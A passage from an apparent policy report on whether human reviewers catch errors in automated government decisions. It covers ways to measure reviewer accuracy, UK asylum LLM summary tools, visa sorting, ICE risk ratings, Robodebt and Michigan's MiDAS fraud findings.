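The three designs that made people think first more than tripled the share of AI errors they avoided, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests people lost some correct answers when the AI was right. Participants also found these designs more complex. When Buçinca and colleagues counted only answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement, the designs significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding thought. The three designs did about equally well, so the study doesn't show that recording a decision first is better than a short delay.

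An agency can go further and keep the person's judgement separate from the AI's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide independently and a second person settles any disagreement. They used more than 41,000 recorded human decisions from ten datasets, including medical images and predictions of rearrest. The arrangement was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

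It also did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. People often made the same mistake as the AI, and then either nobody looked again or the second person made it too. Ana's reviewer could easily do the same if he saw only the tax record. He would independently conclude that she earned too much, and his agreement with the model would look like confirmation. Asking for his judgement first therefore helps little unless he also gets new evidence.

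### Disagreeing without extra work or risk

If officials must write a reason to release a claim but can confirm its refusal with one click, tired officials will confirm more refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* cites an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. An agency can ask for one sentence for either decision. To confirm Ana's refusal, the reviewer would have to name the fact and the rule that support it, and his sentence would also give her letter a statement of reasons. Writing 40 such sentences a day, at a minute each, would take him 40 minutes.

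Reviewers need enough time to use the evidence they get. Ana's reviewer gets forty flags a day, and at 20 minutes each, the agency would need almost two people to review them. It could instead have reviewers check fewer things in each case. In one American state, experienced caseworkers took less than five minutes to check a food benefit case for income errors alone, and about seven and a half minutes when they also checked other parts. An agency should time its own staff on real files before it sets a quota.

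Giving reviewers formal authority to override a decision doesn't help if managers punish them for using it. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), its guidance on human oversight, describes a Polish system that sorted jobseekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to change it. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

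An agency can protect reviewers by judging an override on the evidence the reviewer had at the time, even if the override turns out to be wrong. But some reviewers will then overturn more correct outputs, so the agency still has to measure their mistakes.

### Four ways to measure review

An agency can plant errors by giving reviewers cases in which it knows the model's output is wrong and counting how many they correct. It also needs cases with outputs it knows are right, because a reviewer who released every claim would have a perfect catch rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed (2026)* gives the usual formulas for separating skill from willingness to intervene. With c for the catch rate and f for the false override rate:

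sensitivity = Φ⁻¹(c) − Φ⁻¹(f)

threshold = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(c) + Φ⁻¹(f)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. For the reviewer in the earlier example, who catches 40% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs, the formulas give a sensitivity of 1.8 and a threshold of about 1.15. Instructions can change a threshold, but improving low sensitivity requires better evidence or training.

Planted errors test only for mistakes the agency has thought of. An agency that didn't know back pay causes errors, for example, wouldn't plant a back-pay error. Blind re-decision can uncover mistakes the agency hasn't thought of. A second official decides a random sample of cases again without seeing the model's output or the first decision. The sample should include claims the model cleared as well as those it flagged. For the US food benefit, state auditors already re-examine a random sample of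 cases every month. They interview the household again and collect new information, which is essential because an auditor who read only Ana's file would repeat the reviewer's mistake.

The time an official spends on each case is easier to record. Eight seconds is too short to read the file, but a long review may only mean that he left the file open while he was away. The agency would learn more from a log of the records he opened.

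The fourth measure compares how often reviewers override the model with how often the model is wrong, which the agency can estimate from the re-decided sample. Even if the two rates match, the review may be useless. Suppose the model makes 1,000 refusals, 100 of them wrong, and three reviewers each override 100:

| Reviewer | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
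| Usually recognises errors | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| Overrides at random | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Overrides only correct refusals | 0 | 100 | 200 |

Comparing the override rate with the model's error rate can still put an upper limit on how well reviewers are doing. If the model is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers override 2% of its outputs, they catch at most a fifth of its errors. If they override 30%, at least two-thirds of their overrides are mistakes.

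Without an error rate, an override rate doesn't set limits on the share of errors that reviewers corrected. According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system was wrong in 5% of cases, officers might have corrected every error or none, but if it was wrong in 20%, they corrected at most a quarter. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. If an agency responded by setting a minimum override rate, its reviewers could meet it by overriding correct recommendations.

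### How many errors to plant

The number of planted errors an agency needs depends on how precise an estimate it wants. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected catch rate and m is the margin of error. For a catch rate of 40% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.01, or 92.2, which rounds up to 93. If reviewers then caught 37 of the 93, the agency could be fairly confident that their true catch rate was between 30% and 50%.

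| Margin of error | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 |
| 10 points | 93 |
| 5 points | 369 |

Ninety-three planted errors are enough to tell a weak safeguard from a good one, but not to detect a modest improvement. The agency would need about 385 planted errors before a redesign and another 385 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 50%. It should also estimate the catch rate separately for each important kind of error, since reviewers may notice mistyped figures but miss misapplied rules.

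Ten reviewers who each get one planted error a week would reach 93 in just over nine weeks. About one in 200 flags would contain a planted error, so errors would stay nearly as rare as usual. If the agency planted an error in one of every five flags, reviewers would start to expect errors and probably catch more than they normally do. The formula also assumes each result is independent. If the ten reviewers differ a lot in ability, the true margin is wider than 10 points.

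Blind re-decision needs far more cases to reach the same precision. If 4% of fraud refusals are wrong, a sample of 500 will contain about 20 errors, which gives a margin of error of 21 points. To find 93 errors, the agency would have to re-decide about 2,300 refusals. Re-decision also identifies correct outputs, which the agency can use to estimate the false override rate. Estimating a rate of 2% to within one point takes about 750 correct outputs.

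### Planting errors among real claims

Other fields already test people this way. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center disguises mock cases as ordinary work in six of its sections, including toxicology and firearms. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). *Blind testing in firearms* cites research suggesting that forensic analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, so open tests may overstate their accuracy.

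A benefits agency should not create test errors by changing the outputs for real claimants. If reviewers caught 40% of 93 errors, they would miss 56, and each of those claimants would get a wrongful refusal unless another check stopped the letter. Invented claimants avoid that danger, but the agency still has to block their payments and letters and keep them out of its fraud statistics and training data. Reviewing 93 invented files at 20 minutes each also takes 31 hours away from real claimants.

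The planted files must also be convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that planted luggage images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the tests less effective. An invented claimant with back pay would need three months of plausible tax records and someone to answer as the employer when the reviewer phones.

Planting errors also means deceiving staff. The agency can reduce the deception by telling reviewers that it plants errors, without saying when, and by showing them the result soon afterwards. The EDPS recommends the airport method partly because it gives this feedback, which reviewers of real claims rarely get. Airports also use the results to identify weak screeners. A benefits agency would be wise not to discipline reviewers over a few planted cases, since so few cases would measure one person's performance very imprecisely and the threat could make others afraid to use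 their judgement.

### Acting on the results

If reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the remedy may be outside their control. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task from its oversight, which they divide into three layers. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs, systemic oversight changes the model or the working arrangements, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. They judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. At Ana's agency, the board that chose the 0.70 threshold would belong to the systemic layer. It needs the results of the planted-error test and the power to lower the caseload or suspend the model.

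Current rules expect testing and human oversight but leave organisations to make important choices about measures and pass marks, according to Yorke's analysis of 37 UK and EU documents. Yorke proposes a short record of the system's intended use, the version tested, the cases excluded, the rule for sending outputs to review, who is responsible and what would trigger further action. The record should also list what nobody has tested. Yorke's study did not test reviewers, so an agency adopting the record should add its own reviewers' catch rate and false override rate, with margins of error.

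A claim that people check a system's outputs is weak evidence that the review works unless it comes with figures on how many errors they catch. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but the survey figures don't show how many errors those checks caught.

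### Whether agencies should prove that review works first

Green argues that governments have relied on human oversight without evidence that people can provide it. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise the official's discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Under those seven, reviewers should generally be able to override the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green objects that officials with the power to override often use it badly, that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that training doesn't eliminate automation bias.

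Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they rely on a reviewer to control it. An agency would have to consider whether the algorithm violates basic rights, how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would test the combination outside live casework, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. It would go ahead only if the tests suggested that decisions would improve and that people could do the oversight expected of them. It would then publish its justification and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for this step is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

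This standard could keep worse human decisions in place. Green cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants, yet when the case for an algorithm is mixed, he would by default leave the decision to humans alone. Berger and colleagues found that people did better with AI advice than without it at every level of skill. Suppose officials working alone get 15% of 100,000 decisions a year wrong, and the same officials with a model get 9% wrong, although they catch only a fifth of the model's errors. The system would fail Green's test of oversight, but rejecting it would mean 6,000 more mistakes a year.

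Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways. He is right, but those reforms may be slow or may not happen, and nobody would require the same proof that officials make good decisions without an algorithm. His caution is more persuasive when a model would introduce a new kind of error. Officials working alone might misread back pay in some cases, while a faulty model could flag every claimant who received it. The Wisconsin bail trial also showed that better predictions don't guarantee better decisions.

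The agency could separate the two things Green asks it to prove. Evidence that decisions improve overall, without more wrongful refusals, would justify using the model, but the agency would need evidence that reviewers catch errors to justify calling them a safeguard. If it had only the first kind of evidence, it could still use the model, but it would have to protect claimants in other ways, such as gathering better evidence before a refusal. In the EU it might also need a law that authorises fully automated decisions.

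## Immigration decisions

Immigration authorities usually defend their automated tools by saying that an official makes the decision. They have published little evidence that those officials notice the tools' mistakes, and applicants often don't know that a tool was used. Some mistakes can't be undone, because a government that wrongly refuses a refugee may return her to the people she fled.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

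The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, gives asylum caseworkers two tools built on a language model. Asylum Policy Search answers questions by finding and summarising the ministry's notes on conditions in a claimant's country. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a 2026 investigation by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, all decision-makers have had the search tool since July 2025 and all caseworkers have had the summary tool since April 2026. Both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so a newer model might make fewer mistakes.

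| | Policy search | Interview summary |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Summary of country notes, with references | Summary of the transcript, without references in the pilot |
| What the caseworker must still read | The full country note | The transcript and all other evidence |
| What the claimant learns about the tool | Nothing | Nothing |
| Known errors | No error rate; 5% of pilot users surveyed lacked confidence in its accuracy | 9% faulty in the pilot; 22% of a later sample failed a first check |

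The Home Office says that neither tool makes decisions. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document. In October 2026, a spokesperson said the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office has promised updated evaluations, and the independent borders inspector was considering whether to investigate the tools.

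Norris also said that the ministry gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI hasn't changed this. But a claimant would expect a caseworker to work from her interview record. She has no reason to suspect that the caseworker also has a machine-written version of it.

### What the error figures show

In the 2024 pilots, specialists checked every interview summary before caseworkers could use it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

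Between April and July 2026, after the wider rollout, specialists checked 203 summaries. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, leaving 19 unexplained. Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second check, which 30 of 56 failed. The legal information network EIN's account of the full investigation, *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, also gives the 203 summaries, the 22% failure rate and the 30 failures at the second check.

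| Test | Faulty summaries | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the first check | 45 of 203 | 22% | 17–28% |
| Failed both checks | 30 of 203 | 15% | 11–20% |

These intervals account only for random sampling error, and it isn't clear how the specialists chose the summaries. The missing 19 could also change the first figure, which would be 32% if they had all failed.

The rise from 9% doesn't prove that the tool got worse, because the two tests measured different things. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries with missing information. The later marking form has five criteria, but a summary fails only if it is not useful as a guide to the case or scores badly for factual consistency. Leaving out the most important facts comes under relevance, which can't fail a summary by itself. A summary with a serious omission could therefore have failed in the pilot and passed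 in 2026, unless the specialist also judged it not useful. Summaries that specialists would have kept in the pilot could also have failed in 2026 for not being useful. The pilot also involved only two offices.

In the pilot, specialists removed the faulty summaries before they could mislead anyone. Now most summaries reach caseworkers unchecked, which matters more than the change in the percentage. The Open Rights Group estimates that 0.3% were checked, by comparing 203 checks with about 70,000 cases, based on an average of 17,515 cases a month. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries it produced. If many of those cases had no summary, the true share is higher, but even with only 20,000 summaries it would be about 1%. At the sampled failure rates, every 10,000 summaries would include roughly 1,500 to 2,200 faulty ones.

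Caseworkers rarely report these faults. Illingworth notes that an inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in four months. Some caseworkers may have spotted a mistake, used the transcript instead and told nobody, so the ministry can't rely on the number of reports to find out what share of mistakes caseworkers catch or how often the tool fails.

The pilot found no effect on the quality of decisions, but it was too small to detect even a large one. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the borders inspector's report, found that in the year to October 2025, 6% of sampled decisions either probably had the wrong outcome or contained a grave error on a matter such as safeguarding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from that baseline, a study would need to check about 350 decisions made with the tool and 350 made without it. The pilot's comparison group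 logged 95 cases, and assessors checked only some of those. The pilot also gave caseworkers summaries that specialists had already approved, so it provides little evidence about the effect of unfiltered summaries.

Less is known about the search tool. The inspector found that its effectiveness and reliability "varied". In a mid-2025 survey by the inspectorate, 138 caseworkers rated the accuracy and relevance of whatever AI tools they had used, and 72 were positive and 21 negative. In April 2026, Norris said that specialists were still testing the search tool, but by August his successor had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

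### How a summary shapes a human decision

Suppose a claimant says through an interpreter that police questioned him in March and came back in May for his brother. Every sentence in the summary is true, but it mentions only the questioning in March. The caseworker, who decides the claim herself, then reads a letter from the claimant's sister about a raid in May. She takes it for a late addition to the story and refuses the claim partly because the account seems inconsistent.

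She could have found the May visit in the transcript, but the summary gave her no reason to look for it. Omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer sees no sign of them, and reviewers in experiments missed errors for the same reason. A summary can also influence a caseworker who reads the transcript, because she starts with an idea of which events matter. A legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group warned that the tools may "filter out" crucial information, EIN reported in March 2026.

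The caseworker starts with the search tool's summary of country notes, which already condense reports from many sources. If the tool leaves out a paragraph about a minority within a minority, she may conclude that a region is safe for someone who would be in danger there. The ministry requires her to open the full note, which is a useful safeguard if she reads beyond the passage the tool pointed her to.

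Illingworth argues that the time savings contradict the claim that caseworkers still read everything. In the pilot, people with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. He concludes that summaries save time only to the extent that they replace the record. This goes a little too far, since people can read a long document faster once they know its outline, and some caseworkers used the summaries to refresh their memories. But some said they saved hardly any time because the summaries lacked references, which suggests that checking a summary properly uses up much of the time it saves.

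In 11 interviews after the pilot, caseworkers said they didn't think the summaries had influenced them. That is a small sample, and people can't easily tell what they would have decided without a summary. Working conditions make careful checking less likely. In the inspectorate's survey, 84% of 252 caseworkers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work over its quality. Inspectors also found that some staff had used general chatbots inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, so the approved tools may not be the only ones affecting decisions.

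Claimants are best placed to notice an omission. They can correct the interview record, but they never see the summary. Any mistake by the interpreter passes into the transcript and then the summary, where it's harder to recognise. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that nobody outside the ministry knows whether the pilot's faulty summaries were more common for some languages or nationalities. If they were, a single error rate for all claimants would hide the difference.

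### Choosing people for enforcement

A third Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends which immigration cases officials should act on first and what action to consider for each. It follows rules written by staff and doesn't learn from past cases. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation.

Privacy International, a campaign group that has studied the training materials, reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. The Home Office's account in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) doesn't contradict this. The ministry said that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. It also said that accepting a recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in another system. That entry is extra work, but any enforcement action requires it, and rejecting still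 takes more effort at the moment of judgement. In the experiment on emissions data, an extra step of this kind led people to let more errors through. The size of the effect here is unknown because there are no figures on how often officials reject IPIC's recommendations and how often they should.

Privacy International and the Home Office also disagree about what the tool recommends. Privacy International found references to deportations and immigration bail conditions in the training materials. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only picks cases for attention and never recommends whether to grant bail or refuse an application. Both accounts could be accurate if the tool suggests reviewing someone's bail conditions without suggesting a result. Even so, being selected may start a process that ends in the person's removal.

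Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, which describes the group's August 2025 complaint, argues that migrants can't challenge the tool because the ministry doesn't adequately inform them about it. The ministry reviews a random sample of the tool's data and rules once a year, but no error rate is public.

The ICO let the ministry keep parts of the user guides secret because people might use them to avoid enforcement. The man who had requested the guides replied that, to do so, a migrant would need to know how much each factor counts and be able to change that factor. He has a point about factors such as nationality or date of arrival, which nobody can change. The ministry's argument is stronger for details of planned operations, or for anything a person could change to move down the list.

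### The visa sorting tool

The Home Office withdrew an earlier tool after a legal challenge. From 2015, the tool sorted visa applications into green, amber and red, partly by nationality. Officials saw the colour and made the final decision. They examined red applications more closely and refused them more often. Applicants didn't learn their colour, and the list of nationalities that counted against them was secret.

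The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, argued that the tool discriminated by nationality and reinforced its own ratings. Suppose one country is rated red and another green, but 10% of applicants from each don't qualify. If officials detect 90% of the unqualified applicants from the red country but only 30% of those from the green one, they will refuse 9% of all applicants from the first and 3% from the second. Anyone who uses those refusals to update the ratings will conclude that the first country is three times as risky.

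The ministry suspended the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case, so there is no ruling on whether it was lawful. The ministry promised to redesign the tool but didn't accept the allegations. Three years earlier, the borders inspectorate had warned that the tool's colour rating could become the real decision. Officials could disagree with the rating, but this couldn't fix the faulty data because the officials themselves were producing it.

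### Canada's automatic approvals and its visa spreadsheets

Canada's immigration department allows automation to approve part of an application but not to refuse it. In 2018 it began using a model to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India, and in 2022 it extended this to visitor visa applications from all countries. The system approves eligibility in straightforward cases, and an officer then checks for other obstacles, such as a criminal record. Officers decide the remaining cases themselves. The department publishes a general description of the system. Refused applicants receive the officer's reasons but no explanation of how their application was sorted.

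Letting only officers refuse applications protects people from automatic refusals, but applicants can still be treated unequally. Suppose applicants from two countries are equally strong. The system approves the eligibility of 60% of applicants from the first country and 20% from the second, and officers assess the rest and refuse a quarter of them. As a result, 10% of all applicants from the first country are refused, compared with 20% from the second.

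| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible automatically | 60% | 20% |
| Assessed by an officer | 40% | 80% |
| Refused | 10% | 20% |

The second country's refusal rate is twice as high, although the system hasn't refused anyone. Checking automatic approvals for mistakes wouldn't reveal this. The department would also have to give officers a random sample of files from both countries, without the sorting results, and compare their decisions.

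Chinook, a separate Canadian tool, has caused more litigation. It copies details from the department's case system into a spreadsheet, so an officer can see many applications as rows and work through them quickly. It also supplies standard wording for refusal notes. The department says Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions. But officers may see only the details in the row unless they open the full file, and they can select a plausible reason for refusal instead of writing their own.

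In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that software called Chinook had made the decision. The Federal Court found that an officer had made it, with input "assembled by artificial intelligence". The judge held that Chinook's involvement was not a reason to overturn the refusal because only the reasonableness of the decision mattered, and that a different approach would "elevate process over substance".

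Applicants can challenge the content of an officer's reasons even if they know nothing about the software. In *Patel v. Canada* (2020), which concerned a refused study permit, the Federal Court accepted that visa officers work under great pressure and can give brief reasons. Under *Vavilov*, however, those reasons must still respond to the evidence in the file. If the notes say that a student has weak ties to her home country, for instance, she can point to evidence of her job and family there that the officer ignored.

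Comparing the officer's reasons with the file works less well when the standard wording happens to fit the case, because a judge can't tell whether the officer opened the file. A log of the documents the officer viewed would help, particularly if the department doesn't keep the spreadsheets.

### Detention and surveillance in the United States

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment across the United States in 2012 and 2013. An officer enters information about an arrested person, including criminal history and family ties. The program rates the risk that the person will disappear or endanger the public, and recommends what to do. The officer and a supervisor see the ratings and can depart from the recommendation. Detainees have not routinely received a copy of the assessment.

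Civil liberties lawyers obtained records on people in the New York area whom the program had rated low-risk. ICE released about 47% of them between 2013 and June 2017, but only 3% between then and September 2019. In 2017, ICE also changed the program so that it could no longer recommend release.

These are release rates, so they don't show how often officers followed the program. Before the change, officers may have detained some low-risk people because the law required it or because the program recommended it. After the change, the program no longer recommended release, so officers who detained nearly everyone would have appeared to follow its recommendations almost perfectly. That agreement would not show whether the program was right. In March 2020, a federal judge in New York ordered ICE to stop applying a blanket no-release policy and to consider each case individually.

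A newer dispute is about which tools need safeguards at all. The safeguards in the White House memorandum of April 2025 apply only if a tool's output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has said that several immigration enforcement tools don't meet this test because staff don't rely fully on their output. In the opinion piece *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, objects that people can't review an output without being influenced by it.

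Influence alone doesn't meet the memorandum's test, since a minor detail can influence a decision. Froude argues more persuasively that border surveillance towers play a part in selection. They detect what may be a person and send agents an alert, which determines where the agents go and therefore whom they encounter. The department says the system merely alerts agents to an object, and an agent who arrives can easily tell a person from a cow. But the phrase "*a* principal basis" allows for more than one, so an agent's later judgement doesn't automatically make the alert unimportant.

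The case for safeguards is stronger for a tool that identifies individuals. ICE also uses an app called ELITE to map potential deportation targets in an area. An agent at the door can see that someone is there, but can't see whether the records used to select that person are wrong. Having a human involved doesn't show that anyone checked those records, so the department should have to show what its staff check before they act, and with what evidence.

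### What each system would need

Each system would need a different combination of explanation and review:

| System | Explanation for the person | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum interview summary | The summary, in a language the claimant understands, before the decision | Caseworker checks it against the transcript and cites the transcript in the reasons |
| Asylum policy search | The country evidence behind a refusal, with its source and date | Caseworker reads the full note; specialists regularly test the answers |
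| Enforcement priorities | The recommended action and the personal data behind it | Official opens the file and gives a reason whether accepting or rejecting |
| Visa sorting | The evidence and rule behind a refusal, and a public list of sorting factors | Officers assess a random sample without seeing the rating |
| Detention assessment | The ratings and the data used, explained through an interpreter | Prompt hearing before someone independent of the agency |
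| Surveillance and target selection | Afterwards, the records that led agents to the person | Agents verify those records before an arrest |

Timing matters most for asylum. A refused claimant in the UK normally has 14 days to appeal. In that time she may need to find a lawyer and have the refusal translated, so a copy of the summary sent with the refusal would leave her little time to check it. If she saw it soon after the interview, she could add the missing raid before anyone judged her credibility. This would delay some decisions and cost money for interpreters. To reduce the cost, the ministry could have caseworkers work from the transcript, as they did before, when it can't arrange a translation of the summary.

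Review must also finish before removal, because a successful appeal can't protect someone the government has already returned to danger. For a refusal, a second caseworker could read the transcript without seeing the summary or the first decision. Doing this for every claim would take far more staff, and reviewing grants is less urgent because a mistaken grant doesn't put the claimant in danger.

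The Home Office would need larger samples to know whether its summaries are good enough. If a fifth are faulty, specialists would have to check about 250 summaries in each major interview language to estimate the fault rate for that language to within five percentage points. They should count serious omissions as faults. The Home Office could also test whether caseworkers notice faults by giving them invented cases with deliberate omissions.

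Governments will object that some of this information must stay secret. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a paper for the Open Rights Group, says that British officials routinely cite national security when they refuse requests about border technology. According to the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ministry could withhold information about its asylum pilot evaluations because it concerned policy still under development and material given in confidence. Neither reason justifies hiding a claimant's own summary from her. The ministry could give prompts, test results and enforcement rules to the borders inspector in full, and let him publish the error rates without the details that would help people evade the rules.

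## Benefits decisions

Some of the automated systems that harmed the largest numbers of benefit claimants used simple arithmetic. An agency could have explained the calculation in two sentences, and a claimant who saw it could have shown why it was wrong. Other agencies scored people with models that few claimants knew about and relied on officials to catch the models' mistakes.

### Robodebt's average

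Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a yearly total from their employers. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system worked in five steps:

1. It took the person's pay for the whole tax year.
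2. It spread that pay evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that the report was right.
5. If the person didn't prove it, the department demanded repayment.

Suppose Sam is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, when he claims a benefit and reports no earnings. He then finds a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming, so he earns A$26,000 that year. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$200 in that fortnight.

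| For each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What the average implied |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$600 − 0.5 × A$800 = A$200 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |
| **Debt over 13 fortnights** | **A$0** | **A$5,200** |

Sam reported everything correctly and still gets a bill for A$5,200. Anyone whose pay varies earns less than their average in some fortnights, which is when they are most likely to need benefits. Ana Ruiz's agency made the opposite mistake by counting three months' pay in one month.

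Professor Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he had spotted the problem in 2017 but thought "they can't possibly have done that".

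The department had compared tax data with claimants' reports for years before Robodebt. It used the mismatches to choose about 20,000 files a year, and an officer investigated each one. Robodebt removed the officer from this process. By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the Royal Commission considered the removal of human intervention a key factor in the harm.

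The officers' work had included finding out what a mismatch meant. Under Robodebt, the average counted as the person's income unless the person disproved it. Some debts went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who had thrown away old payslips could be unable to disprove the average despite having done nothing wrong.

The letters made this harder. They didn't explain why or how the department had calculated a debt, and for some periods they gave no phone number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. They told people to check the information from the tax office. Sam would have checked his A$26,000, found it correct, and perhaps concluded that he owed the money. He also needed to be told, "We have assumed that you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight from July to December." The Royal Commission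 recommended telling people when a decision is automated and how to challenge it, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, but Sam could have been told both without learning about the averaging.

Averaging was also unlawful, because it didn't follow the method for calculating income in the Social Security Act. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, but the 2015 Cabinet proposal didn't mention it. The Ombudsman reviewed the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues during work on the Cabinet proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, but it cleared four other people. The scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised against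 it in September 2019.

In June 2026 a court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency let a program called MiDAS accuse people of fraud, in many cases without any official looking at the claim. The state later reviewed the findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

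| Review | How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

People usually quote the 93% figure, which comes from the first batch. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that batch, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts. The other figures are from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). If the first batch is part of the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. Across both kinds of case, it reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. That total excludes 4,955 cases that people had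 already appealed.

Claimants could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. In most reversals, the person had been overpaid but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. Among reversals in the cases with staff involvement, 5% involved no overpayment and 13% led to a refund, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The program may often have identified overpayments correctly but mislabeled them as fraud, which requires intent that payroll records don't show.

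Some reversals came from an error much like Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that people hadn't earned those wages in the weeks they claimed benefits.

The investigators may not have caused the drop from 85% to 44%, because the program referred only some cases to them, and those cases may have been stronger to begin with. Nearly half of the fraud findings that investigators handled were still wrong.

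Few people could appeal in time. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency hadn't given accused people proper notice, so they missed the deadline, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that by May 2017 the agency's employees were again investigating and deciding cases. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue the state for damages over the lack of due process.

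### Cuts to care hours in Idaho and Arkansas

Claimants in two other American states sued over formulas that reduced their home care. In Idaho, a formula set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. When budgets fell in 2011, the state didn't explain why in its notices and at first treated the formula as a trade secret.

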